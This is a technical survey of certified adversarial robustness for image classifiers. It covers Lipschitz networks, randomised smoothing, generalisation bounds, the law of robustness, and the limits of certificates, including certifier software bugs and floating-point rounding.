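In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues reported roughly 74% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, the best-known result for adversarial training. Brau and colleagues still list it as the state of the art for empirical robustness in 2026. This figure is accuracy under $\ell_\infty$ attacks, without a guarantee, and training used 300 million generated images, so it is not comparable with LipNeXt's certified 81.7% at an $\ell_2$ radius of 36/255.

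The closest match among the results above is BRONet's 21.0% accuracy under attack at the usual $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255. Adversarial training does far better by this measure, although BRONet was not trained for robustness in that norm. The hKR network did better in the earlier CelebA experiment, which used the $\ell_2$ norm, but that experiment covered only one two-class task and older methods.

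### Randomised smoothing at the same radius

Randomised smoothing gives certificates in the $\ell_2$ norm, so it can be compared with Lipschitz networks at the same norm and radius. Hu and colleagues compare LipNeXt only with other Lipschitz networks, even at the radius of 1 that they took from the smoothing literature, so their 22.4% on ImageNet is not evidence that Lipschitz networks certify as many images as smoothing does. Prach and colleagues note that smoothing can reach state-of-the-art robustness when a denoising step removes some of the added noise before classification.

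For two classes, the smoothing formula gives a radius of $\sigma\Psi^{-1}(p_A)$. With noise of standard deviation σ = 0.5, a radius of 1 requires the correct class to receive at least 97.7% of the votes, because Ψ(2) = 0.977. The base classifier has to recognise images in which each colour value typically changes by half of the full brightness range. Less noise makes the images easier to recognise but limits the radius. With σ = 0.25, the earlier limit of about 3.8σ for 100,000 noisy copies is 0.95, which is below 1.

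A radius of 36/255 is much easier. With σ = 0.25, the correct class needs only about 71% of the votes.

The main advantage of Lipschitz networks is that they need only one evaluation per certificate. Randomized smoothing needs thousands to tens of thousands per image according to Hu and colleagues, or up to 100,000 according to Prach and colleagues. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) proposes a faster version, but its experiments on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet still include settings with 100,000 samples.

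Smoothing with 100,000 samples would take 5,000 times as much computation per image as a very large Lipschitz network, even if one evaluation of that network took 20 times as much as one evaluation of the classifier used for smoothing. Prach and colleagues conclude that smoothing cannot serve real-time applications.

The computation that smoothing requires also affects the benchmarks. Hu and colleagues note that most smoothing experiments use at most 1,000 test images. An accuracy of 50% on 1,000 images has a 95% margin of error of about three percentage points, compared with one point on 10,000 images.

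Experiments usually keep the probability of a wrong smoothing certificate below 0.1% per image, which allows an average of up to ten wrong certificates per 10,000 images. Lowering this probability requires more samples or gives smaller certified radii.

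## How much data and how many parameters does a smooth classifier need?

The best CIFAR-10 network in the previous section fails to certify 18% of test images at a radius of 36/255, although a classifier exists that labels every training image robustly at much larger radii. These failures may therefore come from a lack of data or parameters. Several theorems relate the error on new inputs to the score margin, the Lipschitz constant and the number of training examples.

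### Why the ratio of margin to Lipschitz constant matters

If a score function with Lipschitz constant L has a score margin of at least γ on every training example, any two examples with opposite labels must be at least 2γ/L apart. On an interval of length 6, with L = 1 and γ = 1, at most four points can all be at least 2 apart, so any five points have some labelling that no such function can fit with this margin. The largest number of points that a class of functions can label in every possible way with margin γ is its fat-shattering dimension. If a function from the class fits far more examples than this with margin γ, the fit probably reflects a real pattern that will hold for new inputs too.

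Only the ratio γ/L matters here, as it did for certified radii. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) points out that a generalisation bound based on the raw margin alone would be invalid.

### How the sample requirement grows with dimension

Gottlieb and colleagues turn this counting argument into a bound for any space with a distance. They measure its complexity by the doubling dimension k, defined so that $2^k$ balls of half the radius are enough to cover any ball. A line has k = 1, and in d-dimensional Euclidean space k is proportional to d. If the data have diameter Δ and the function has score margins of at least 1 on all n training examples, then with probability 1 − δ its error rate on new inputs is at most

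$$\frac{2}{n}\left(D \log_2\frac{34en}{D}\,\log_2(578n) + \log_2\frac{4}{\delta}\right), \qquad D \le (16L\Delta)^k.$$

For the machine readings, L = 1, Δ = 6 and k = 1, so D is at most 96. The bound falls below 10% only after about 1.1 million examples, although the readings take just four values. How D grows is more informative than the constants, which are clearly pessimistic.

Suppose 1/L, the radius certified for every training example, is a tenth of the diameter Δ. Each extra dimension then multiplies the limit on D by 160. According to Gottlieb and colleagues, the error in k dimensions starts to fall roughly as 1/n once n passes a number of order $(L\Delta)^k$, which is 10 in one dimension and 10 billion in ten. They note that for some distributions, the number of examples needed by the nearest-neighbour rule, itself a Lipschitz classifier, must grow exponentially with the dimension.

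A second version of the bound allows some training errors. It includes the fraction of training examples misclassified, plus a term that falls more slowly, as $1/\sqrt n$. Misclassifying a few examples can still lower the bound if it allows a smaller L, because halving L divides the limit on D by $2^k$, or about a thousand in ten dimensions.

Images vary in fewer ways than their pixel count suggests, but still in too many for these bounds to give a practical training set size. In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert used nearest-neighbour distances to estimate that CIFAR-10 has an intrinsic dimension of about 28. At that dimension, the training set would need at least $10^{31}$ images for a typical test image to have a training image within a distance of about 1.

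### A bound for deep networks

The bound above covers every L-Lipschitz function, but a particular network can compute only some of them. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, use the weight matrices $A_1, \dots, A_m$ to get a bound that depends on the input dimension and the number of parameters only through logarithms. For 1-Lipschitz activations that map zero to zero, the error rate on new inputs is at most the share of training examples with a score margin of γ or less, plus a term of order

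$$\frac{B\,R}{\gamma\sqrt{n}}, \qquad R = \prod_{i=1}^{m} \|A_i\|_2 \left(\sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{\|A_i^\top - M_i^\top\|_{2,1}^{2/3}}{\|A_i\|_2^{2/3}}\right)^{3/2},$$

apart from logarithms and a smaller term for bad luck in sampling. Here B is the root-mean-square length of the inputs. The product of spectral norms is the usual upper bound on the Lipschitz constant, so dividing it by γ gives the inverse of the ratio discussed above. The second factor measures how far each weight matrix lies from a reference matrix $M_i$ chosen in advance, which can be zero or, for residual networks, the identity. The norm $\|\cdot\|_{2,1}$ adds up the lengths of a matrix's columns.

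In a 1-Lipschitz network with orthogonal weights, the product equals 1, but the second factor can be very large. It is about 31,600 for ten layers of width 1,000 with reference matrices of zero. The whole term is then about 1,400 for inputs of Euclidean norm 10, a margin of 1 and 50,000 examples. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound gives no information about the network's error.

Such a bound could still predict which networks generalise better. Bartlett and colleagues tested this with AlexNet, an early convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10 with either true or random labels. The raw score margins looked similar, but after they were divided by RB/√n, they were clearly smaller for random labels than for true ones. During training, the product of spectral norms kept growing after the gap between test and training error had levelled off, but dividing the product by the margin removed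 this growth.

The normalised margins also indicated that MNIST is much easier than CIFAR-10, but that CIFAR-100 is about as hard as CIFAR-10 with random labels. This may be a weakness of the measure, since networks can learn to classify many new CIFAR-100 images but cannot predict random labels on new images. All these comparisons used essentially one architecture, so they do not show whether the bound can rank different architectures.

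### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, ask how smooth a function with p parameters can be if it fits noisy labels. Write each label as y = g(x) + z, where g(x) is the average label at x and z is noise with average variance σ². Even the function g has a mean squared error of about σ² on the training data, so a function with a lower error must have fitted some of the noise. They prove that, with high probability, every function in the class with a training error of at most σ² − ε satisfies

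$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \ge C\,\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}},$$

where n is the number of examples, d is the input dimension and C hides constants and logarithmic factors. The theorem assumes independent examples with labels between −1 and 1, a dimension that is not too small, and three further conditions:

- **Bounded parameters:** the p parameters have at most polynomial size, and a small change in them changes the function only slightly. Without a size limit, a single real number could encode a list of all the functions we might need.
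- **Isoperimetry:** every bounded function with Lipschitz constant L stays close to its mean on most inputs. The probability of a deviation of t or more is at most $2\exp(-dt^2/(2cL^2))$ for some constant c. Gaussian distributions and uniform distributions on spheres and cubes satisfy this condition when suitably scaled. So do mixtures of a limited number of such distributions.
- **Label noise:** σ² is greater than zero.

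The argument is easiest to follow when the labels are pure noise, +1 or −1 at random, and f fits them exactly.

1. **One function rarely fits.** By isoperimetry, f cannot equal both 1 and −1 on large shares of the inputs. One of the two regions has a probability of at most about $\exp(-d/L^2)$. Roughly half of the n examples would have to fall in that region, so the probability of a perfect fit is at most about $\exp(-nd/L^2)$, ignoring constants in the exponent.
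2. **Many functions have more chances.** If the class contains N functions, the probability that any of them fits is at most $N\exp(-nd/L^2)$. This is tiny unless log N is at least about nd/L².
3. **Parameters limit the number of functions.** A fine grid over p bounded parameters approximates the whole class, and the logarithm of the number of grid points is about p. A fit therefore needs p to be at least about nd/L², which rearranges to L ≥ √(nd/p).

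When labels are only partly noise, expanding the squared error shows that a function with error below σ² − ε must correlate with the noise. The same three steps limit that correlation.

The law is close to the best possible. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere are almost certainly at least 1 apart, so we can fit any labels by placing a separate smooth bump at each point. The resulting function has a Lipschitz constant of order 1 and takes n(d + 1) numbers to describe.

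We can also read the law as a generalisation bound. If L is well below √(nd/p) and n is large, every function in the class has a training loss close to its expected loss.

### What the law implies for CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 dimensions each, so nd is about 154 million. If we set the Lipschitz constant to 1 and ignore the unknown factors, the law requires about 154 million parameters. This figure depends heavily on choices that the law doesn't specify, so it doesn't predict the size a robust network needs.

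The largest uncertainty is the scale of the inputs. The law gives this figure when the inputs are scaled so that c is of order 1, as in a cube of diameter 1. With pixel values from 0 to 1, the cube of possible images has a diameter of about 55. Shrinking it to diameter 1 multiplies every slope by 55, so a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 in pixel units has a constant of 55 on the law's scale. For that constant, the formula gives only 50,000 parameters.

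Real images do not fill the cube, so the right dimension d is also unclear. If d is 28, as estimated, nd is 1.4 million. Bubeck and Sellke hope that the law holds for an effective dimension of this kind, but they warn that data confined to a small region behave as if their dimension were larger.

Peter (2026), in *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness*, proves a version of the law with explicit constants, including a leading factor of 1/512. Even with c = 1 and ε at its largest possible value, 1, this version rules out a Lipschitz constant of 1 on CIFAR-10 only for networks with fewer than about 600 parameters.

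The theorem's assumptions may not hold either. It only covers noisy labels, and CIFAR-10's labels may contain little noise. Bubeck and Sellke suggest treating the difficult part of the task as noise, but this is only an interpretation. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops the isoperimetry condition on the inputs and gives a weaker bound for any bounded distribution, of order √(n/p), without the factor d.

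A large Lipschitz constant does not by itself make a classifier fragile, so *The Price of Robustness* (2026) uses the average distance to the decision boundary instead. In Peter's summary, a classifier that fits all n examples has an average distance of at most order $p/(n\sqrt d)$, where p, the logarithm of the number of classifiers in the class, is at least n. For CIFAR-10, $n\sqrt d$ is about 2.8 million, so this bound hardly restricts networks with tens of millions of parameters.

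All these results give conditions that are necessary for a network to be robust but do not guarantee it. Peter cites work by Bombari and colleagues on random-feature models that remain non-robust no matter how many parameters they have.

Bubeck and Sellke call their comparison with experiments "highly speculative". For MNIST, they assume an effective dimension between 15 and 150, which gives an estimate of one to ten million parameters. In experiments by Madry and colleagues, accuracy under attack jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and kept rising until about three million. For ImageNet, the same reasoning gives an estimate of 10 to 100 billion parameters, at least five times as many as in the largest LipNeXt.

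### Problems that are easy to learn but hard to learn robustly

More parameters cannot help if the training data do not determine the robust classifier. Prach and Lampert construct problems in which an accurate classifier is easy to learn but a robust one is not. The first d − 1 coordinates of each input are 1 or −1 at random, and an unknown function φ of these coordinates determines the label. The last coordinate is the label multiplied by a small number δ.

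A classifier that uses only the last coordinate is always right, but an attacker can set that coordinate to zero by moving the input a distance of δ. A robust classifier has to learn φ, which has no pattern. For 1,000 training examples, the construction uses 17 coordinates, so φ has 65,536 possible inputs and the training set covers at most 1.5% of them. Once the attacker has removed the last coordinate, a learner can only guess on the other inputs to φ, so its error under attack, averaged over all choices of φ, is at least 49.2%. A classifier that computed φ would make no errors at any radius below 1.

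CIFAR-10 partly resembles this construction. Prach and Lampert split the images into principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the images vary along them. The components after the first 512 account for only 2% of the variance, yet an ordinary network trained on them alone reached about 85% test accuracy. Small perturbations can overwrite such faint features, so a robust classifier cannot rely on them.

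They then removed the 17th to 512th strongest components. The ordinary network still reached 86% accuracy, but the certified accuracy of a 1-Lipschitz network fell from 62% to 35%. The 16 strongest components let the 1-Lipschitz network fit many training images robustly, but much of what it learned did not carry over to new images.

### What more training images add

To measure the effect of data, Prach and Lampert trained 1-Lipschitz networks on subsets of CIFAR-10's training images. They made proportionally more passes over smaller subsets, so every run used the same amount of computation. At an $\ell_2$ radius of 36/255, each doubling of the training set added about five percentage points of certified accuracy on test images. Given enough training, convolutional and fully connected networks performed about equally well.

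The five-point rate applies only to the middle of an S-shaped curve. On CIFAR-100, certified accuracy barely rose while the training set was very small, and on MNIST it levelled off as it approached 100%. Adding computation without more data helped much less, and the benefit diminished.

Researchers including Altstidl and colleagues have supplemented CIFAR-10 with generated images. Prach and Lampert used up to one million. The certified accuracy of their 1-Lipschitz networks kept rising as they added images, but the gains eventually shrank because they did not enlarge the networks. They used a fixed number of passes over the data, so training on larger sets also took more computation.

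The benchmark results for BRONet give a clearer estimate because the architecture and size stay the same. Generated images raised its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 7.7 points at a radius of 36/255 and by 12 points at 108/255. At five points per doubling, adding a million images to the original 50,000 would raise accuracy by about 22 points, so generated images probably help less than the same number of new photographs would. Generated images can also bring in information from outside CIFAR-10. For example, the researchers filtered one set of a million with a model trained on 940 million other images.

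### Data, capacity, optimisation or loose certificates?

Loose certificates can explain only part of the low certified accuracy. The attacks on the medium-sized BRONet, described in the previous section, divide its uncertified CIFAR-10 test images into three groups. The figures are percentages of all test images.

| Radius | Misclassified without an attack | Misclassified only under AutoAttack | Correct under AutoAttack but not certified |
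|---|---|---|---|
| 36/255 | 18.9 | 5.0 | 6.2 |
| 72/255 | 18.9 | 11.4 | 14.4 |
| 108/255 | 18.9 | 18.5 | 22.2 |

Exact certificates for the same network could certify at most the additional images counted in the last column. These are about a fifth of the uncertified images at radius 36/255 and more than a third at 108/255, so tighter certificates would matter more at larger radii.

A lack of capacity is unlikely to explain low certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. Prach and Lampert trained a fully connected 1-Lipschitz network for 3,000 epochs without data augmentation and certified almost every training image at a radius of 1, seven times the usual 36/255, but the network did much worse on test images. The restrictions on the architecture do not prevent good generalisation either. Another 1-Lipschitz network reached 93.2% clean accuracy but no certified accuracy with one setting of the loss,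 and the same architecture reached 76.8% clean and 61.7% certified accuracy with a different setting.

Optimisation is harder to rule out, because fitting the training images this robustly took a very long time. In Dai and colleagues' experiments, adversarial training failed to fit even 3,000 CIFAR-10 images at a radius where a nearly perfect classifier existed. Prach and Lampert's result shows that training can find good solutions on CIFAR-10 at smaller radii, but it doesn't show that ordinary training schedules do.

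The best evidence that data are the main limit comes from comparing training and test images. With the usual augmentation, Prach and Lampert's convolutional network had a certified accuracy of 93% on CIFAR-10's training images and 62% on its test images. Better optimisation or more capacity might recover the 7 points missing on the training images, but the 31-point gap between training and test accuracy reflects a failure to generalise.

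The balance may differ on larger datasets. Hu and colleagues say that Lipschitz networks often underfit even CIFAR-100, and they report that LipNeXt was still improving with model size at the billion-parameter scale. This is compatible with the CIFAR-10 results, because a network that can fit 50,000 images in thousands of passes may still underfit ImageNet, whose size allows far fewer passes.

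## Which errors and attacks does the guarantee leave open?

More data and larger networks can raise certified accuracy, but a certificate covers only perturbations up to a specific radius in a specific norm. The certified prediction can still be wrong, and a bug in the software that computes the certificate can make it invalid.

### From Euclidean to maximum-norm radii

If an attacker changes each of d coordinates by at most ε, the perturbation δ satisfies

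$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{d} \delta_i^2} \le \sqrt{d}\,\varepsilon,$$

with equality when every coordinate changes by exactly ε. A certified $\ell_2$ radius of r therefore guarantees an $\ell_\infty$ radius of $r/\sqrt d$. For a CIFAR-10 image, 36/255 becomes about 0.65/255, roughly a twelfth of the 8/255 in the usual $\ell_\infty$ test.

Converting in the other direction, from $\ell_\infty$ to $\ell_2$, also loses coverage. An $\ell_\infty$ certificate of 8/255 guarantees an $\ell_2$ radius of only 8/255, because an $\ell_2$ attacker can put the whole perturbation into one coordinate.

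The factor of √d is a worst case. For a linear score with weights w, the $\ell_\infty$ distance to the boundary is $|f(x)|/\|w\|_1$, and $\|w\|_1$ equals $\sqrt d\,\|w\|_2$ only if all the weights have the same absolute value. If only k weights are non-zero, the factor is at most √k. A network may therefore withstand larger $\ell_\infty$ attacks than its $\ell_2$ certificate guarantees.

### Why maximum-norm networks need a different design

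We could avoid the conversion by making the network 1-Lipschitz in the $\ell_\infty$ norm. A linear layer has this property if the absolute values of each unit's weights add up to at most 1. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) proved that networks made only of such layers and elementwise activations cannot certify useful radii even on some very simple tasks.

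One such task is the logical OR of d binary inputs. The label is 0 if all inputs are 0, and 1 if exactly one of them is 1 (these d + 1 cases are enough). Any two cases are 1 apart in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, and the score $\max_i x_i - \tfrac12$ certifies a radius of ½ for all of them. A standard network cannot do this, as we can see by comparing each unit's value on the all-zero input with its values on the d inputs with a single 1.

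1. **First layer.** Switching on input i changes a unit by $|w_i|$. Over all d inputs, these changes add up to at most 1.
2. **Activation.** A 1-Lipschitz activation cannot enlarge any of the changes.
3. **Later layers.** Each unit takes a weighted sum of earlier units, with absolute weights that add up to at most 1. Its d changes therefore also add up to at most 1.
4. **Output.** The difference between the two classes' scores has changes that add up to at most 2, so for some input it changes by at most 2/d. If the network classifies both that input and the all-zero input correctly, their margins add up to at most 2/d. One margin is at most 1/d, and its certified radius is at most 1/(2d).

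With 784 inputs, the number of pixels in an MNIST image, the limit is about 0.0006 instead of 0.5. Zhang and colleagues prove the same limit for every non-constant Boolean function that depends only on how many inputs are 1. They also show that when a standard network approximates the maximum of d numbers between 0 and 1, its error is at least ½ − 1/(2d) for some input. Always answering ½ gives an error of at most ½, so when d is large, the network's worst-case error can be only slightly lower than that of a constant.

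The result holds for any 1-Lipschitz activation, including the absolute value, which preserves the gradient norm. Preserving the gradient norm is therefore not enough in the $\ell_\infty$ norm. In the $\ell_2$ norm, a network can compute max(a, b) by rotating the pair to (a + b, a − b)/√2 and taking an absolute value. Each row of that rotation has length 1, but its absolute weights add up to √2, which exceeds the $\ell_\infty$ limit of 1.

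Networks of $\ell_\infty$-distance neurons avoid the limit. Each neuron computes

$$\|x - w\|_\infty + b,$$

which is 1-Lipschitz by the triangle inequality. If every entry of w is −c, b = −c and no input is below −c, the neuron returns exactly the largest input. Two layers of such neurons can represent any Boolean function. MaxMin networks can also compute maxima, but only two numbers at a time. With four layers and 784 inputs, their error in approximating the maximum is still at least 0.495 at some point.

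SortNet, which Zhang's group proposes, generalises both approaches. Each neuron sorts its inputs and takes a weighted sum of the sorted values. Sorting is slow, so the practical version uses weights proportional to 1, ρ, ρ² and so on. With these weights, training can avoid sorting by dropping each input with probability ρ and taking the maximum of the rest, which equals the weighted sum on average if the inputs are non-negative.

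On CIFAR-10, SortNet certified 56.9% of test images at an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 2/255 and 40.4% at 8/255. The networks trained with interval bounds in the benchmark section certified 62.7% and 35.3%, so SortNet did better only at the larger radius. Zhang and colleagues cite proofs that randomised smoothing cannot give useful $\ell_\infty$ certificates beyond a radius of order $1/\sqrt d$.

### Certified mistakes

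Brau and colleagues stress that a certificate proves that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. Certified robust accuracy counts only correct predictions, but computing it requires labels, which aren't available in deployment. The user sees a prediction and its radius, but the prediction can still be wrong.

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, reports how many test inputs are certified as robust, and how many are both certified and correctly classified. The difference is the number of inputs that are certified but misclassified. The table gives both figures as percentages for fully connected ReLU networks trained for certification. HIGGS is a two-class particle physics data set with 28 standardised features.

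| Data set | $\ell_2$ radius | Clean accuracy | Certified | Certified and correct | Mistakes among certified predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 98.4 | 95.7 | 95.4 | 0.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.25 | 89.1 | 83.7 | 79.5 | 4.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 57.7 | 46.1 | 36.0 | 22 |
| HIGGS | 0.1 | 71.9 | 82.9 | 62.7 | 24 |

On CIFAR-10, more than a fifth of the certified predictions are wrong, compared with 42% of predictions on all test images. Certified predictions are therefore more likely to be correct, but a certificate is weak evidence of correctness when the classifier is inaccurate. These CIFAR-10 and HIGGS networks are much less accurate than the best available classifiers, which should make fewer certified mistakes.

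A correct prediction can also become wrong inside its certified radius. Tramèr and colleagues showed in 2020 that small perturbations could change the class human labellers gave an image while provably robust models kept their original predictions. The guarantee ensures this kind of mistake because it prevents the prediction from changing when it should.

This problem limits how large the radius should be. With an $\ell_2$ radius of 1.58 on MNIST, an attacker can turn two black pixels white. With a radius of 5, the attacker can turn 25 white, enough to add a short stroke to a digit. A radius of 36/255 on CIFAR-10 is much less likely to allow a change of class, but the guarantee also covers far fewer attacks.

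### Patches, rotations and changes of meaning

Many changes that people barely notice, or easily ignore, are large in every p-norm. The table gives the $\ell_2$ lengths of four changes to a 32 by 32 colour image with pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Change | $\ell_2$ length | Multiple of 36/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Every colour value rises by one of 255 brightness steps | 0.22 | 1.5 |
| Every colour value rises by 13 steps | 2.8 | 20 |
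| A 5 by 5 patch changes each of its colour values by 0.5 | 4.3 | 31 |
| A full-height vertical edge with a contrast of 0.5 moves by one pixel | 4.9 | 35 |

Brightening the whole image by the smallest possible amount moves it outside the standard radius. Rotating the image by four degrees moves points near its border by about a pixel, so it can change the image as much as the moving edge does. The network may still classify all these images correctly, but a certificate at 36/255 is no evidence that it does.

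A Lipschitz network can certify such transformations only over a tiny range. If we move the edge by a fraction t of a pixel and interpolate between neighbouring pixels, the image changes by about 4.9t in the $\ell_2$ norm. A certified radius of 36/255 therefore covers shifts of up to about 0.03 of a pixel.

Another option is to choose a distance that suits the expected changes. Brau and colleagues describe a method by Abad Rocamora and colleagues that certifies text classifiers against a limited number of edits. Adding or deleting a word then counts as a small change, even though deleting "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence. No simple distance can separate all harmless changes from all changes of meaning by their size.

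### The case for certification despite these gaps

*Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* defends the p-norm guarantee as a minimum requirement for models in security-critical uses. An attacker who can edit a digital image freely can also make small changes, so a classifier that fails against small changes is not secure against them. Robustness to tiny pixel changes is less relevant to physical attacks, because someone who puts a sticker on a road sign cannot control every pixel that a camera records.

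The paper also argues that certification can end the cycle in which researchers propose a defence and others break it with a stronger attack. It suggests that accuracy, robustness and certifiability may not fundamentally conflict, and that robustness to small changes may have benefits beyond security. The first argument is the most specific to certification, because adversarial training can also make a model more robust but gives no proof. Certification rules out stronger attacks only within the certified radius, and only if the program computes that radius correctly.

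### When the software overstates the radius

Many certifiers estimate a layer's spectral norm with the power method. For any vector v, the ratio ‖Wv‖/‖v‖ is at most the norm of W, so the method approaches the true value from below. If it stops early, the Lipschitz bound is too small, which makes the certified radius too large.

The power method can underestimate a layer's norm. For example, W = diag(2, 1) has a norm of 2. Starting from (0.1, 1), the method gives 1.19, 1.78 and 1.98 after one, two and three steps. Starting from (0, 1), it gives 1 at every step. If it underestimates the norm of each of ten layers by 10%, the certified radius is 2.9 times as large as the correct bound would allow.

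Gram iteration approaches the spectral norm from above. It repeatedly replaces W by $W^\top W$, which squares the spectral norm. After n steps, it takes the Frobenius norm of the result, which is never less than the spectral norm, and then takes n square roots to undo the squaring. For the same matrix, the estimates after zero, one and two steps are 2.24, 2.03 and 2.001. Stopping early therefore makes the certificate smaller but leaves it valid.

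Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found more serious errors in the published code for GloRo, the training method that adds an extra class for uncertified inputs. One error affected models with small weights. To exploit it, they trained an ordinary MNIST network, then repeatedly halved the weights of its second-to-last layer and doubled those of its last layer. This rescaling leaves the network's predictions and Lipschitz constant essentially unchanged, but the code calculated a far smaller constant.

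At an $\ell_2$ radius of 1.58, the code reported that 98.42% of the 10,000 test images were both correctly classified and certified. Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the certified images, so the network's true robust accuracy was at most about 13%. Its clean accuracy was 98.45%.

A second error made the code certify any input with equal scores for all classes, although such an input lies on the decision boundary. An attacker with access to the weights can search for such an input by gradient descent, and the code then certifies it at every radius. Rounding could also reduce the computed Lipschitz constant to zero for networks with extremely small weights.

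Tobler's group wrote a new certifier in Dafny, a programming language that can check mathematical proofs about code. The certifier uses Gram iteration and exact fractions. On an MNIST network trained with GloRo's method, it certified 95.74% of test images at a radius of 0.3, compared with 95.76% for the GloRo code, so the errors made almost no difference to the result for this network. They matter most when an attacker can supply the model or craft its inputs.

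### When the network itself rounds

The verified certifier assumes that the network computes with exact real numbers. Deployed networks use floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits, so rounding can make two outputs differ by a fixed amount however close their inputs are. The floating-point output is therefore not a Lipschitz function of the input.

Murray showed that the looseness of Lipschitz certificates does not always absorb this error. For each of three networks in 32-bit arithmetic, he found 30 counterexamples, in which the prediction changed within the distance that the verified certifier had guaranteed. These distances were tiny, between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. A separate search at the standard radii, restricted to valid 8-bit images, found no counterexamples for these networks.

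An attacker who chooses the weights can make rounding errors much worse. Murray added 1,000,000 to every unit in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and cancelled the addition in the output layer. This has almost no effect in exact arithmetic. But 32-bit numbers near a million are 0.0625 apart, so adding a million to 0.3 and subtracting it again gives 0.3125.

The altered network still classified 98.33% of test images correctly, and the certifier still issued certificates for 9,549 of them at a radius of 0.3. For 24 of these, Murray found another valid image within the radius that the network classified differently. Similar changes produced 204 false certificates on Fashion-MNIST and 370 on CIFAR-10. These counts are lower bounds, because the search can miss counterexamples.

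The corrected certificate subtracts a separate allowance for rounding. Let $\hat m_j(x)$ be the computed score of the predicted class minus that of rival class j, and let $L_j$ be a Lipschitz bound for the exact difference. The prediction is safe within radius ε if, for every rival,

$$\hat m_j(x) - L_j\,\varepsilon - \left(E_j^{\text{input}} + E_j^{\text{ball}}\right) > 0.$$

$E_j^{\text{input}}$ bounds the rounding error in the difference at x, and $E_j^{\text{ball}}$ bounds it at every input within ε of x. The proof needs both because it uses the computed difference at x to bound the exact one, applies the Lipschitz bound to limit how much the exact difference can change at the perturbed input, and then bounds the computed difference there. A further check ensures that no number becomes too large for the format.

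Murray obtains these allowances by bounding the error layer by layer. Each layer can amplify the error it receives by slightly more than its spectral norm, and it adds new error that grows with its width and the size of its inputs. One can also get tighter bounds by running the network in 64-bit arithmetic before deployment and measuring how much its values differ.

The table shows the loss in certified accuracy for networks that run in 32-bit arithmetic. The figures are percentages of test inputs that are both certified and correctly classified.

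| Data set | Assuming exact arithmetic | Allowing for rounding | With 64-bit measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.4 | 95.2 | 95.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 79.5 | 78.5 | 79.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 36.0 | 17.0 | 27.5 |
| HIGGS | 62.7 | 59.1 | 62.0 |

The basic correction for rounding removes more than half of the certificates on CIFAR-10. The rounding allowance grows with the length of the input vector, and CIFAR-10 inputs are about 207 times as long as the certified radius, compared with 35 times for the images in a handwriting task. Network size does not explain the loss, because a network with the same hidden layers lost only about one percentage point on the handwriting task.

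The corrected certifier rejected all the counterexamples and needs only milliseconds per input. It lost no certificates in 64-bit arithmetic but certified nothing in 16-bit arithmetic. Brau and colleagues raise a related concern about LipNeXt, whose Lipschitz bound depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline because it uses reduced precision in training.

Some gaps remain even with this correction. A computer checked Murray's proofs, but not the Python program that implements them. The theory also assumes standard rounding, but some software replaces very small numbers with zero. Murray extends the theory to that case, but without a machine-checked proof.

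### Flagging suspicious inputs to ordinary networks

All these certificates require a network with a usable Lipschitz bound, which most pretrained classifiers lack. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes leaving the classifier unchanged and rejecting inputs that look like the result of an attack.

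Suppose an attacker moves an input by at most ε and changes the predicted class from A to B. Before the attack, B's score was no higher than A's. If the difference between two scores changes by at most K per unit of distance, B's lead over A after the attack is at most Kε. A detector that refuses every input with a score margin of Kε or less therefore catches every successful attack within distance ε, however the attacker found it.

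With a valid K, this test refuses exactly the inputs that the ordinary certificate fails to cover at radius ε. It does not make the network more robust, and it refuses even clean inputs if their margins are small. It still accepts clean inputs that the network misclassifies with a large margin.

For pretrained networks, Zhang and colleagues replace the global bound with a local estimate in two detectors. One compares the input with a copy that the defender has perturbed, and the other also uses typical margins near the input. The estimate can be too low. Suppose the score is 100(x − 2), clipped to between −1 and 1, and an attacker raises a reading from 1.5 to 2.5, which changes the score from −1 to 1. If the defender compares 2.5 with 2.6, the score is 1 at both points, so the estimated slope is zero and the margin of 1 looks safe.

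Zhang's group therefore separates attacks that the detectors reject without proof from those where the local estimate is large enough to prove the rejection. On CIFAR-10 with VGG16, an older convolutional network, the detectors rejected every successful attack tested within the radius, but only 62% to 82% of these rejections were proven. Taking the largest of several local estimates raised the proven share by up to 34.8 percentage points, but it took longer and made the detectors reject more clean images.

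The method is practical only if it rejects few clean images. On ImageNet-1k, with a vision transformer and an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.1, the detector rejected all tested attacks and 3.6% of clean images. A\textsuperscript{2}D, an earlier detector without guarantees, rejected 89.5% of attacks and 11.2% of clean images. At a radius of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, however, one of the new detectors rejected 93.6% of clean images. Adversarial training of the classifier reduced this to 32.2% while the detector still rejected at least 99% of attacks, but the method then no longer had the advantage of leaving the pretrained network unchanged.

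When the classifier refuses an input, Zhang and colleagues suggest sending it to a human reviewer, asking for another form of identification or safely stopping the vehicle. An attacker could exploit this by triggering refusals. They give a sticker on a stop sign as one motivating example, but the guarantee does not apply if the sticker exceeds the $\ell_2$ radii they test, which a visible sticker can easily do.
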